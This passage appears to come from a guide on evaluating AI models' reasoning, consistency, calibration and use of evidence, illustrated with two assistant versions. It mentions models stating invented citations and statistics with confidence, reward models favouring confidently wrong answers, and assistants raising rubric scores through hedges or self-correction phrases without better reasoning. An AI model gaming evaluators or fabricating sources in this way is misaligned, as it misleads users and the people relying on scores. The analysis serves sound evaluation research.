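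The prompt also gives a default score of 4 to a response that only presents facts and doesn't need an argument. A response that omits reasoning the question requires should get a 0, so the score of a purely factual response depends heavily on whether the judge treats an argument as necessary. If B stopped drawing conclusions in a tenth of its answers, and the judge raised each of those from 3 to 4, B's coherence score would rise by 2.5 points out of 100 without any improvement in its reasoning.

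Even with detailed instructions, a model judge may not score what people mean by coherence. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons between model judges and human raters from 70 papers. The median correlations were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for coherence and fluency, and they varied widely between studies. One possible reason is that judges mix up the criteria. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that models of the time did mix them up.

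### Scoring each step

Researchers who score written reasoning step by step use several criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort them into four groups:

- groundedness: the step agrees with the information in the question or the documents supplied with it
- validity: the step contains no error of logic or calculation
- coherence: earlier steps have supplied what this step needs
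- utility: the step helps to reach the correct final answer

Validity here is a property of a step, not of a score. Step 3 of the mortgage answer is invalid, but it has utility because it leads to the right answer. Coherence in this list is also narrower than step coherence. If the assistant had begun with "£21,000 is less than £22,000", that step would be valid because a reader could work out both figures from the question, but incoherent in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense because the answer hasn't shown how to get them.

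Some researchers consider this kind of coherence more subjective than the other criteria, because people disagree about how much an argument may leave out. For example, one group marked the statement that a thing contains its parts as a necessary step, and another marked it as unnecessary. An expert and a beginner could therefore score the same answer differently, so a rubric should specify the intended reader.

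Programs can check some steps without a judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, suggests verifying arithmetic, checking formal proofs and replaying an assistant's tool calls. An arithmetic check would confirm step 2 of the mortgage answer but miss the fault in step 3, which contains no calculation.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to score the steps of mathematics solutions. Each problem had its own rubric, which listed steps a good solution should include, mistakes to avoid, and optional insights that earn extra credit. The judge decided whether each item applied to the solution and which numbered step it belonged to. The researchers then used the results to reward individual steps while training a model.

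Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed with it on 89.3% of items about whether the solution met the criterion or made the mistake described. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. When both the researchers and the judge assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

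So the judge was better at telling whether a solution met an item than at identifying the step where it did. The judge and the human annotators chose different steps about a fifth of the time, and randomness in the judge explains little of this. When the researchers ran the judge ten times on each of ten solutions, its choices of step agreed with each other 99.7% of the time. The annotators were also researchers on the study, so independent raters might have agreed with the judge less.

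Xie and colleagues also had a model check every step in about 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B. The checker judged each step as if the earlier ones were correct, so that one mistake wasn't counted again at every later step. In the 388 solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of the solutions (194) had at least one wrong step. An evaluator could therefore score these solutions at 82% by counting correct steps, or at 50% by counting solutions with no wrong steps.

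Rewarding individual steps seemed to improve the reasoning, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On problems from a mathematics competition, 14 of 30 solutions (46.7%) had a right answer and no wrong steps after training with scores for each step, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) after training with one rubric score per solution.

Training on either kind of score also led the model to write more phrases in which it corrected itself. The average rose from 0.9 per solution before training to 25.4 after training with one score per solution and 14.8 after training with a score for each step. A rater who takes such phrases as a sign of careful reasoning could be fooled in the same way.

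The method will be harder to apply to A and B. Xie and colleagues told the model to put a numbered heading on every step, and note that they haven't tested the method on less structured reasoning. In advice about a mortgage, a sentence may contain two inferences or none. The developer's raters would have to agree on where the steps begin and end before they could agree on which ones are wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

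*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

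The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt in a family, are all correct. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The calculation starts with one prompt. If a model got *c* of its six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

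C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six correct tries give 1. Five give 5/15, or one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws avoid the wrong answer. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores. A model that got 23 of a family's 24 tries right would therefore score 96% on single tries and only 33% on the strict measure.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models reached 86% because their errors clustered on particular prompts. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11.

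The strict measure also differs from consistency across rewordings, because some variants have a different right answer. The right answer to the mortgage question changes when the loan falls to £50,000, so an assistant that recommended the 5% deal every time would be consistent but would fail that family. The 86% reflects inability as well as inconsistency, because on average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

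It also isn't an estimate of how models do on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and A and B answer in text. On families without images, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

Requiring consistency can make a small difference between models look much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when consistency was required. The smaller gap will matter more to someone who asks one question and checks the answer, while the larger one may matter more to a business that runs the same task unattended all day.

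The developer can't measure consistency from the existing scores, because each version answered each prompt only once. Rewording one prompt from each of the 40 topics in three ways would add 120 answers per version. Although there is no answer key, raters could still judge whether two recommendations conflict.

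## Calibration

An assistant can give the same answer to every wording of a question, sound certain each time, and still be wrong. *Calibration* is the match between the confidence an assistant states and how often its claims are true. If it says "I'm 80% sure" about many claims, about 80% of them should be true. Nobody can judge this from one claim, because even a well-calibrated assistant will sometimes be wrong when it is 80% sure.

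Calibration differs from accuracy, the share of claims that are true. An assistant that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

Calibration also differs from *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* asked 12 older models how confident they were in their answers. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Qwen2-72B's average confidence of 57.7% almost exactly matched its accuracy of 57.8%. But its confidence averaged 58.6% on right answers and 56.5% on wrong ones, so a doctor could hardly have used it to decide which answers to check.

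A model can sound cautious without being calibrated. Developers can get hedges, words such as "possibly" that soften a claim, just by asking for them. *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper on getting models to express their uncertainty faithfully, includes a prompt that gives the model "a shy and bashful personality". Hedges help the reader only if the model uses them for the claims that are more likely to be false. An assistant that says "possibly" about everything is underconfident if most of its claims are true.

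### The Brier score and calibration error

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% about everything scores 0.25.

To find the *expected calibration error* (ECE), an evaluator sorts claims into groups with similar confidence. Within each group, the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

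ECE = sum over groups of (share of all claims in the group) × |average confidence − share true|

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and 70 are true. The table shows three ways it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier calculation | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70% for all 100 | (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 | 0.21 | 0 |
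| 90% for 50 (45 true), 50% for 50 (25 true) | (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25) / 100 | 0.17 | 0 |

Lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 70% for every claim improves calibration. It removes 20 percentage points of overconfidence, which lowers the Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. Splitting the claims into two groups then improves discrimination. The share of true claims is 20 points above the overall rate in one group and 20 points below it in the other, which lowers the Brier score by another 0.04. The split leaves the ECE at zero, and accuracy is 70% throughout.

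The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination and with how many claims are true, so it can't measure calibration alone. An assistant that is right about 90 claims out of 100 and assigns 100% confidence to all of them has a Brier score of 0.10. That is better than every score in the table, although the assistant is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If B had a lower Brier score than A, the reason might be only that more of B's claims were true.

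*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* treats a lower Brier score as better calibration. It compares the confidence that models expressed with the probability they assigned internally to the words of their answer. The internal probability had the lower Brier score for every model, but expressed confidence did better on a variant of calibration error for some of the larger models.

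ECE has the opposite weakness, because it ignores discrimination. An assistant can get a perfect score by giving its overall success rate as its confidence in every claim. The score also depends on how the evaluator groups claims by confidence. If the assistant in the last row had its confidence backwards, 25 of its 50 claims at 90% would be true, as would 45 of its 50 claims at 50%. With one group for each confidence level, its ECE would be 0.40. With a single group covering 50% to 100%, the errors would cancel and its ECE would be zero. Narrower groups avoid this, but they contain fewer claims, so chance alone can produce larger gaps between confidence and accuracy.

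*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) tested ways of correcting real models' overconfidence on factual questions. Rescaling a model's confidence by a formula cut the ECE from 0.357 to between 0.166 and 0.185, but the model was still overconfident in 53% to 69% of its wrong answers. Asking the model to assess its own answer lowered the ECE only to 0.340 but cut the share of wrong answers given with too much confidence from 88.5% to 39.7%, so someone worried about confident mistakes would prefer it despite its worse ECE.

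### What "likely" means

Both measures need numbers, but most answers express confidence in words, so an evaluator has to turn each phrase into a probability. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used a model judge to estimate from each sentence how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The judge consistently gave phrases like "almost certain" higher values than phrases like "unlikely".

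Ranking hedges by how confident they sound is easier than assigning each one a value, because readers disagree about the values. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how much confidence they hear in the same hedge, and suggests representing each hedge by a range of readings instead of an average. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several models to score how confident each statement sounds, so that their individual biases average out, and gives them people's readings of hedging phrases as a reference.

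Averaging how people interpret a word like "likely" can hide miscalibration. Suppose an assistant calls 100 claims "likely" and 70 are true. It is underconfident by 10 points for a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60%, and overconfident by 15 points for one who takes it to mean 85%. The average of the two readings is 72.5%, so the assistant looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it misled both readers.

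Models also use hedges differently. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) checked the factual claims of two models and grouped the claims by the hedge each model used.

| Wording | True, Qwen | True, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Claims with more confident hedges were true more often, so the hedges carry some information. But claims that Qwen marked with "I believe" or "likely" were false more often than true, which few readers would expect. The study reports only the order of the hedges and gives no ECE for them, because the words have no numeric value.

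The bottom row is the hardest to score. Qwen wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and an evaluator has to decide how much confidence a plain statement expresses. Counting it as 100% would give those answers a Brier score of 0.41, while counting it as 60% would give 0.24. That choice could easily affect the score more than any difference between A and B.

### What a reader can judge

The developer's raters read each answer and score its calibration from 1 to 5. They have no record of which claims proved true, so they can judge only whether the hedging fits their own impression of how certain the claims ought to be. This *reader-graded calibration* differs from *outcome-based calibration*, which compares confidence with the facts.

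A reader can still catch some unjustified confidence. If an answer says that a new timetable "almost certainly" caused a fall in exam results, and its only evidence is that the fall came afterwards, a rater should mark it down for overconfidence even if the timetable turns out to be responsible. This kind of score is useful, but it measures how well the argument on the page supports the stated confidence, and it can be higher or lower than a calibration score based on outcomes.

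If a confidently worded answer cites an invented survey of teachers, the confidence looks justified, and a rater who doesn't look for the survey gives a high score to a false claim. A rater may also think an assistant rash for stating a specialist fact without a hedge, when the assistant is right and the rater has just never heard of it. Raters are most likely to be misled when they know less about the subject than the assistant does, which is also when people most need its help.

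Language models usually don't hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was only a weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The wording scored 0.56 for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

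Some questions in that study left out what they referred to, so a model had to assume a meaning to answer them. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A rater who reads the question the same way as the model may not notice any reason for uncertainty.

Explanations for patients have the same problem. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relation between models' stated certainty and their accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of the errors in the worst category. The figure was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. All the models tested belong to earlier generations.

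### How tone affects the score

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research as establishing that a confident tone makes people trust an answer more, even when it is wrong, and that hedging makes them trust it less. Hedging is useful when it lowers trust in the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people who worked with an AI partner. When the experimenters put hedges on exactly the turns where the partner was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another condition, the system placed its own hedges, and 69% of them fell on wrong turns. People accepted 49% of the correct turns it hedged by mistake, against 87% when the same turns had no hedge. This second result is only suggestive, because the overall difference between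 that condition and the one without hedges was not statistically significant. It fits the idea that people discount a hedged statement whether or not it is correct.

Model judges often penalise hedging too. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave seven models pairs of job-interview answers with similar content, one hedged and one confident. Every model scored the hedged answers lower on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One pair explains Big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. The hedged answer says the notation is "mainly" about the worst case, while the confident one omits that word. The hedged answer is more accurate because the notation can describe other cases too.

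In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed scientific papers that researchers had rewritten in a confident style. Adding hedges lowered the scores all three gave, but adding boosters, words that strengthen a claim, didn't reliably raise them. So at least for these reviewers, a confident style helped mainly because it lacked hedges.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how an unbiased scorer should rank answers:

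correct and direct ≥ correct but uncertain ≥ wrong but uncertain ≥ wrong and direct

The paper tested reward models, which score answers to train other models. All of them significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a model on such scores rewards it for sounding sure.

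*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that model judges can also have the opposite bias, rewarding longer, more hedged descriptions of images even when the content stays the same. In a dataset of answer pairs rated by GPT-4V, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones among pairs of similar length. This comparison is weaker evidence because the preferred answers may also have been more accurate, but it is consistent with the fixed-content experiment.

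A rubric that includes calibration makes this second bias more likely. If the criterion reads "acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate", raters can easily spot hedges but may lack the knowledge to judge whether they are appropriate, so they can end up counting hedges. B's two-point lead equals a one-level increase in 128 ratings, and each version gets 400 ratings for calibration. If B merely added "this may vary" to its answers and raters raised 32% of its calibration ratings by one level, B would lead by two points without being better calibrated.

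The developer could test for this by writing hedged, neutral and confident versions of some of A's answers, with the content unchanged. *Critical or Compliant?* made its experimental materials this way, by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". If the versions that hedge every claim score higher for calibration, the rubric rewards hedging for its own sake. The developer could also word the criterion so that raters mark down a hedge on a well-established claim as well as a missing hedge on a doubtful one.

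### Measuring calibration in long answers

A long answer may contain twenty claims that deserve different levels of confidence, so one score for the whole answer isn't very informative. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then compares the scores with an independent check of the facts. A false sentence doesn't count against the model if its confidence score is low, because the method assesses only how well confidence matches accuracy. The paper also has models rate the same fixed text, since a model rating its own text could look better calibrated just by writing easier claims.

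When answers don't state confidence as a number, a judge can score how sure each statement sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt to get these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and checks them against people's ratings of long answers. The scores measure assertiveness, not the chance of being right. The prompt ranks "likely" as more assertive than "probable", a distinction many readers wouldn't make.

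Getting a model to hedge in the right places may be harder than measuring its hedges. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined whether hedging makes errors in a model's justifications easier to verify. The researchers ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure. Hedging every response helped about as much as hedging only those, and both gains were small. They conclude that models often fail to detect their own errors.

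An outcome-based check of A and B would start with the verifiable claims in their answers, such as the size of an early repayment fee or the findings of a named study. One group would read each claim in context and say what probability the wording suggests, without looking up the answer. Another group would check the facts without seeing the hedges. The developer could then calculate a Brier score and an ECE for each version. This would leave out forecasts and advice that nobody can check yet, so it would only supplement the raters' scores.

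### How often models guess

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A model gets difficult factual questions with short answers and can't use search or other tools. Its instructions state that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

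The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so a rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model didn't get right, it answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), except those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

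| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model's effort setting can change its results a lot. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the benchmark, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. These figures can't be compared with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones.

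The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and had a net score of 54, so it was wrong on only about 4% of all the questions. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it was right on about 65% and wrong on about 17%. Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Gemini but also about four times as many wrong ones. A model can lead on the net score and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% right at maximum effort, which implies that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions, or more than half of those it didn't get right.

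The rate is related to calibration because, to keep it low while answering many questions, a model must to some extent distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. But the benchmark doesn't collect confidence ratings from the model, so they can't be compared with the outcomes. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model was guessing or confident.

An assistant's hallucination rate can change widely while its calibration stays the same. Suppose the 100 claims from earlier are answers to 100 questions, and the assistant correctly assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them and 50% to the other 50. If it gives all 100 answers, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because every question it fails to answer correctly has a wrong answer rather than a blank. If it gives only the answers it is 90% sure of, it gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong and leaves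 50 blank, so the rate falls to 5/55, or 9%. If it declines every question, the rate is zero. Its confidence in each answer is the same in all three cases, and only its willingness to answer changes.

The model's net score is 40 in both cases where it answers, because its 25 right and 25 wrong answers at 50% confidence cancel out. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Whether a 50% guess is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so someone brainstorming names for an old film may want one, but a pharmacist checking a dose won't.

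Companies also use "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed the figure to 2% later that day. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50% on maximum effort.

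## Use of evidence

The developer of A and B asks raters to score evidence use from 1 to 5. That one rating covers at least five questions, and an answer can do well on some and badly on others.

| Question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Mostly by program |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | Judgement, though a program can check direct quotations |
| Does every claim that needs support have it? | Judgement |
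| Did the assistant find the relevant sources? | By program if there is an agreed list, otherwise judgement |
| Did it weigh them fairly? | Judgement |

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web pages cited by ten older models and research systems existed. A program tried to open each link, then looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% of links also had no archived copy, which suggests that the model invented them. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those pages may once have existed. When three models could use a link-checking tool, their failure rates fell below 1%.

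A working link may still lead to the wrong source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. With a second model as judge, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures cover the second and third questions:

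citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer about mortgages makes 10 claims that need support and has 12 citations.

| Claims | Citations | Do they support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 each | Yes |
| 3 | 1 each | Yes |
| 2 | 3 between them | No |
| 2 | None | – |

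Six of the 10 claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Nine of the 12 citations support their claim, so precision is 75%. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Deleting the four unsupported claims as well would raise recall to 100%, even if they were the most useful part of the answer.

Some benchmarks count supporting citations, which favours long reports. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a widely used set of research tasks, Google's Gemini averaged 111 "effective citations" per report, far more than any other system, but its citations were less accurate than Perplexity's.

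Low recall doesn't mean that the unsupported claims are false. *ReportBench* (2025) tested research systems from OpenAI and Google. Their cited statements matched the source 78.9% and 72.9% of the time, respectively. Models that checked the uncited statements on the web judged 95.8% and 92.2% of them to be true. A reader who wants to verify a claim still needs the citation.

Evaluators also define precision differently. The judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research systems, accepts a citation if it supports "some key points" of the statement. By that standard, about 84% of the citations in the biomedical audit would pass, compared with 37% if only full support counts.

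### From an answer to a score

To calculate these measures, evaluators usually split the answer into claims, match each claim to its sources, and judge whether the sources support it.

Splitting a sentence into claims affects the score because one sentence can make several. For example, a source might confirm only the first half of "The lender charges 3% for early repayment, and most borrowers never pay it". The sentence then has a recall of 0% if it counts as one claim and 50% if it counts as two.

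The evaluator must decide which claims need a citation. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* requires one for concrete facts, numbers and comparisons, but not for transitions or for summaries of claims already cited. A claim without a required citation gets zero. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) check only running text, so wrong figures in a table don't lower the score.

Matching a citation to the claims it supports is difficult when it follows several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies the citation to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage. If the writer meant it to cover only the last sentence, the others will look like citation errors.

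The evaluator then has to obtain the source. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) couldn't extract the text of about 15% of the pages, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left those pages out of the calculations that needed the text. When Onweller and colleagues checked whether a page was relevant, the judge saw only 5,000 characters of it, so it could miss a relevant passage further down a long page.

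The result of the last step depends heavily on which verifier is used. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic verifiers on the same answers. The verifiers flagged between about 3% and 18% of citations as unsupported. When one verifier flagged a citation, another also flagged it less than a third of the time.

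Goo and colleagues also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supporting passages but rejected only 54% of the passages that did not support the claim. The strictest rejected 97% of the non-supporting passages but accepted only 25% of the supporting ones. A two-point difference between A and B would therefore mean nothing if different verifiers had checked them.

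People are slower and don't always agree either. Hirsch and colleagues had pairs of graduate students classify the support for 50 sentences, with a third student settling disagreements. The pairs' chance-corrected agreement was 0.71, and the automatic method matched the final labels 76% of the time. Each sentence took a student about ten minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 667 hours to check ten claims in each of the 400 answers from A and B. The developer would therefore probably check a sample by hand and use a model judge for the rest.

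### Results for deep research systems

Evaluations of deep research systems have produced a wide range of figures.

| Evaluation | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| *ReportBench* (2025) | Cited statements that match their source | OpenAI 78.9%, Gemini 72.9% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025) | Citations whose source supports the statement | GPT-5 79.1%, YouChat 72.3%, Copilot 62.1%, Perplexity 58.0% |
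| Onweller and colleagues (2026) | Cited claims whose facts the source supports | Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5%, GPT-5.4 47.7% |
| Hirsch and colleagues (2026) | Citation recall | AI-Q 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5%, TrajectoryKit 7.1% |

Prompts, judges and definitions differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable. The first two evaluations tested commercial products. Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own research system, and the last row covers open-source systems.

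For all the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, so a reader who clicked on a few links would get too favourable an impression of the citations. More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have read too many.

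High precision can accompany much lower recall. On a larger set of 50 prompts, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. Hirsch and colleagues found that about 31% of its errors were claims not fully supported by the material it was working from. The rest were mostly missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit's errors were worse, since 95% were unsupported claims, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

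Overall quality scores can hide these failures. TrajectoryKit had a recall of 7.1%, but its score for report quality was competitive with MS-Agent's. In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared systems that write literature surveys, including their own. The best three scored between 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10 for content, but their citation precision ranged from 34% to 57%.

Two recent evaluations cover newer models. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, scored nine systems out of 100 for evidence by combining ratings of single reports with comparisons between reports. ChatGPT with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1 and Qwen 3.8 Max came last with 39.6. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) tested ChatGPT with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and put Claude Opus 5 slightly ahead of it for citation quality, 67.3 to 64.4. Gemini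 3.7 Flash was again far behind, with 32.7.

Both evaluations have ties to Meituan, which makes LongCat, one of the systems compared. The judge that Wu and colleagues used was also weakest on evidence, agreeing with people about which of two reports had better evidence in only 47 of 80 pairs (58.75%), with ties allowed. Letting the judge use the results of source checks did not change its agreement with people's overall preferences, which stayed at 69 of 80 pairs.

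Models can catch some of their own citation errors by checking their claims. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), systems claimed 38 times that a paper they had been given closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

Checking citations can't reveal what a report leaves out. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 machine-written reports on possible investments. They found full support for 84.2% of the claims and at least partial support for 93.3%. They also found nine important issues the reports hadn't mentioned.

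### Accurate citations from one side

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a school should ban phones. Of 20 equally good studies, eight found that results improved after a ban and 12 found no change. The assistant makes eight claims, each accurately citing one of the eight favourable studies. Its citation precision and recall are both 100%, but the answer is badly misleading because it omits the 12 studies that found no change.

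*Source recall*, the share of relevant sources that the answer cites, would be 40%, because the answer cites only 8 of the 20 studies. That score would show that studies are missing, but an answer that cited three favourable studies and five others would also score 40% and give a much fairer picture.

Source recall also needs a list of the relevant sources. *ReportBench* uses reference lists, and the two systems found only 3.3% and 3.6% of the sources on them. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best system found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited, and newer systems found at most 25.1%. Such figures can understate how good a search was. OpenAI's reports in *ReportBench* cited about ten sources each, so they couldn't have covered a long reference list. Experts also overlook good papers, and *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that the lists people compile are not a ground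 truth.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested balance more directly, with 168 debate questions. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations of the systems they compared, at 79.1%, but 54.7% of its answers to these questions were one-sided.

The answer about phones could pass this test just by adding "some studies found no effect". The test can also penalise a good answer when nearly all the evidence points one way. A rater needs to know the evidence to judge whether an answer gives each side the right weight, so the developer could have a specialist list the main findings on each side before anyone reads the answers.

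Another check needs less expertise. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers tended to support whichever view the question implied. The developer could ask each version why phone bans work and, in a separate conversation, why they don't. If the two answers cite different studies and reach opposite conclusions, the wording of the question determined which evidence was cited.

### Reports that look complete

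Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 situation reports from humanitarian organisations with 261 by language models, covering five disasters. Situation reports tell aid workers what has happened in a disaster, what people need and who is responding. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from samples of up to 400 English-language tweets from a single day. Each model used two prompts, one of which listed the topics to cover.

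To define completeness, Kumar had a model list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. Kumar then reviewed the 25 most common and merged them into 15 topics, such as casualties, funding and access. A model judge marked each topic as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1) in the report being scored, and the average was that report's completeness.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best group of machine reports on Idai scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from −0.049 to 0.059. The other three judges ranked the professional reports first. The judges received only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off the end of 30 of the 56 professional ones. When Gemini was given the full text of 12 long professional reports from three disasters, their scores rose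 by an average of 0.056, about nine times the machine reports' lead.

The two kinds of report differed far more in their figures. On the three main disasters, the machine reports contained 5.4% to 11.0% of all the numbers in official reports from the same day, and 12.5% to 52.1% of the numbers for deaths, injuries and missing people. A report can get full marks for covering casualties without giving the official death toll.

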